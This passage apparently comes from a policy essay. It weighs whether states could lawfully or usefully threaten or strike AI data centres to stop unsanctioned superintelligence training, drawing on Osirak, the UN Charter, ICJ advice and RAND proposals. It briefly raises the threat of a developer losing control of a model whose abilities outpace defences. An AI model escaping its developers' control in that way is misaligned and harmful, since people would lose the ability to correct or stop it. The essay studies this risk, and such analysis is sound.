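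An attack can also drive a programme into hiding. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq began a larger, secret effort to enrich uranium. A state whose AI cluster was bombed could likewise spread its replacement across ordinary-looking buildings and expel anyone who might report it. The attackers would then know less about the new cluster than they had known about the old one.

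### The law on the use of force

The UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against one another. The main exceptions are action authorised by the Security Council and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues interpret the right of self-defence to include pre-emptive action against superintelligence, because waiting for an attack might leave no chance to respond.

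That interpretation goes well beyond the usual one. Many governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept force against a danger that might develop later. The Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak strike, even though Israel said the reactor would have produced nuclear weapons. Training a model is further from an armed attack than preparing missiles for launch. If the fear is that the developer will lose control of the model, nobody may be planning an attack.

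The Security Council could authorise force against a threat to peace, but any of its five permanent members could veto the decision. That rules out action against the United States or China and probably against a close partner of either. Action might be possible against an isolated state if both powers had joined the treaty.

The treaty could not create this authority by itself. Its members can promise not to retaliate against one another, and might consent in advance to certain actions on their own territory, but a state that never joined has not consented to anything. The UN Charter also prevails over conflicting treaties. Article XII could therefore reduce the political backlash among members to a strike, but it would not make a strike on a non-member lawful.

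Deterrence raises a legal problem even if nobody carries out the threat. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that threatening force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, and they expect international norms to change as governments recognise the danger. Even if they do, a government that bombed a data centre today could not rely on a future rule.

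Milder measures are easier to justify legally. A state can generally refuse visas, trade or technical support unless its treaties forbid it. The legality of covert cyber operations is less certain. An operation that causes damage comparable to a bombing would probably count as a use of force, and even a brief interruption might violate the other state's sovereignty. If an armed conflict had already begun, the attackers would also have to show that the data centre was a military target and that the expected harm to civilians was not excessive.

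### Does a mild measure need a worse one behind it?

Supporters of Article XII and MAIM assume that a state will ignore requests and sanctions unless it risks something worse. Nuclear history supports a weaker version of this claim. The United States persuaded South Korea in the 1970s and Taiwan in the 1980s to end work that could have led to nuclear weapons. Both depended on American protection, so the severe consequence they feared was losing an ally. North Korea had less to lose from American displeasure and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions and the possibility of attack.

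A country that relies on foreign chips, markets or military support may back down if threatened with losing them, so a credible threat doesn't have to involve military force. Force becomes more relevant when the country already has what it needs and expects the model's benefits to make up for any later punishment. Even a credible threat of a strike may then fail to deter it.

States that make a threat must also convince the target that they will drop it if the target complies. If a government expects others to bomb its data centre whatever it does, the threat gives it no reason to stop training. Public conditions for ending an action, like those Article XII requires, would help more if other states announced them before an attack.

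Some analysts at RAND would avoid threats to rival projects altogether. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development, share more information and make their societies more resilient. He expects superintelligence to emerge gradually and unevenly, so no single breakthrough would leave the other side helpless. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also rely on resilience and would not slow American AI progress.

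Resilience would help against a model that makes cyberattacks cheaper or helps someone create a disease. It would not stop an unsanctioned run, and Scher and colleagues doubt that defences could keep up with everything a superintelligence might invent. If Mazarr is right that progress will be gradual, governments can tolerate some violations while they strengthen their defences. But if he is wrong, they may not find out until the model is finished and a strike on the data centre can no longer remove every copy.
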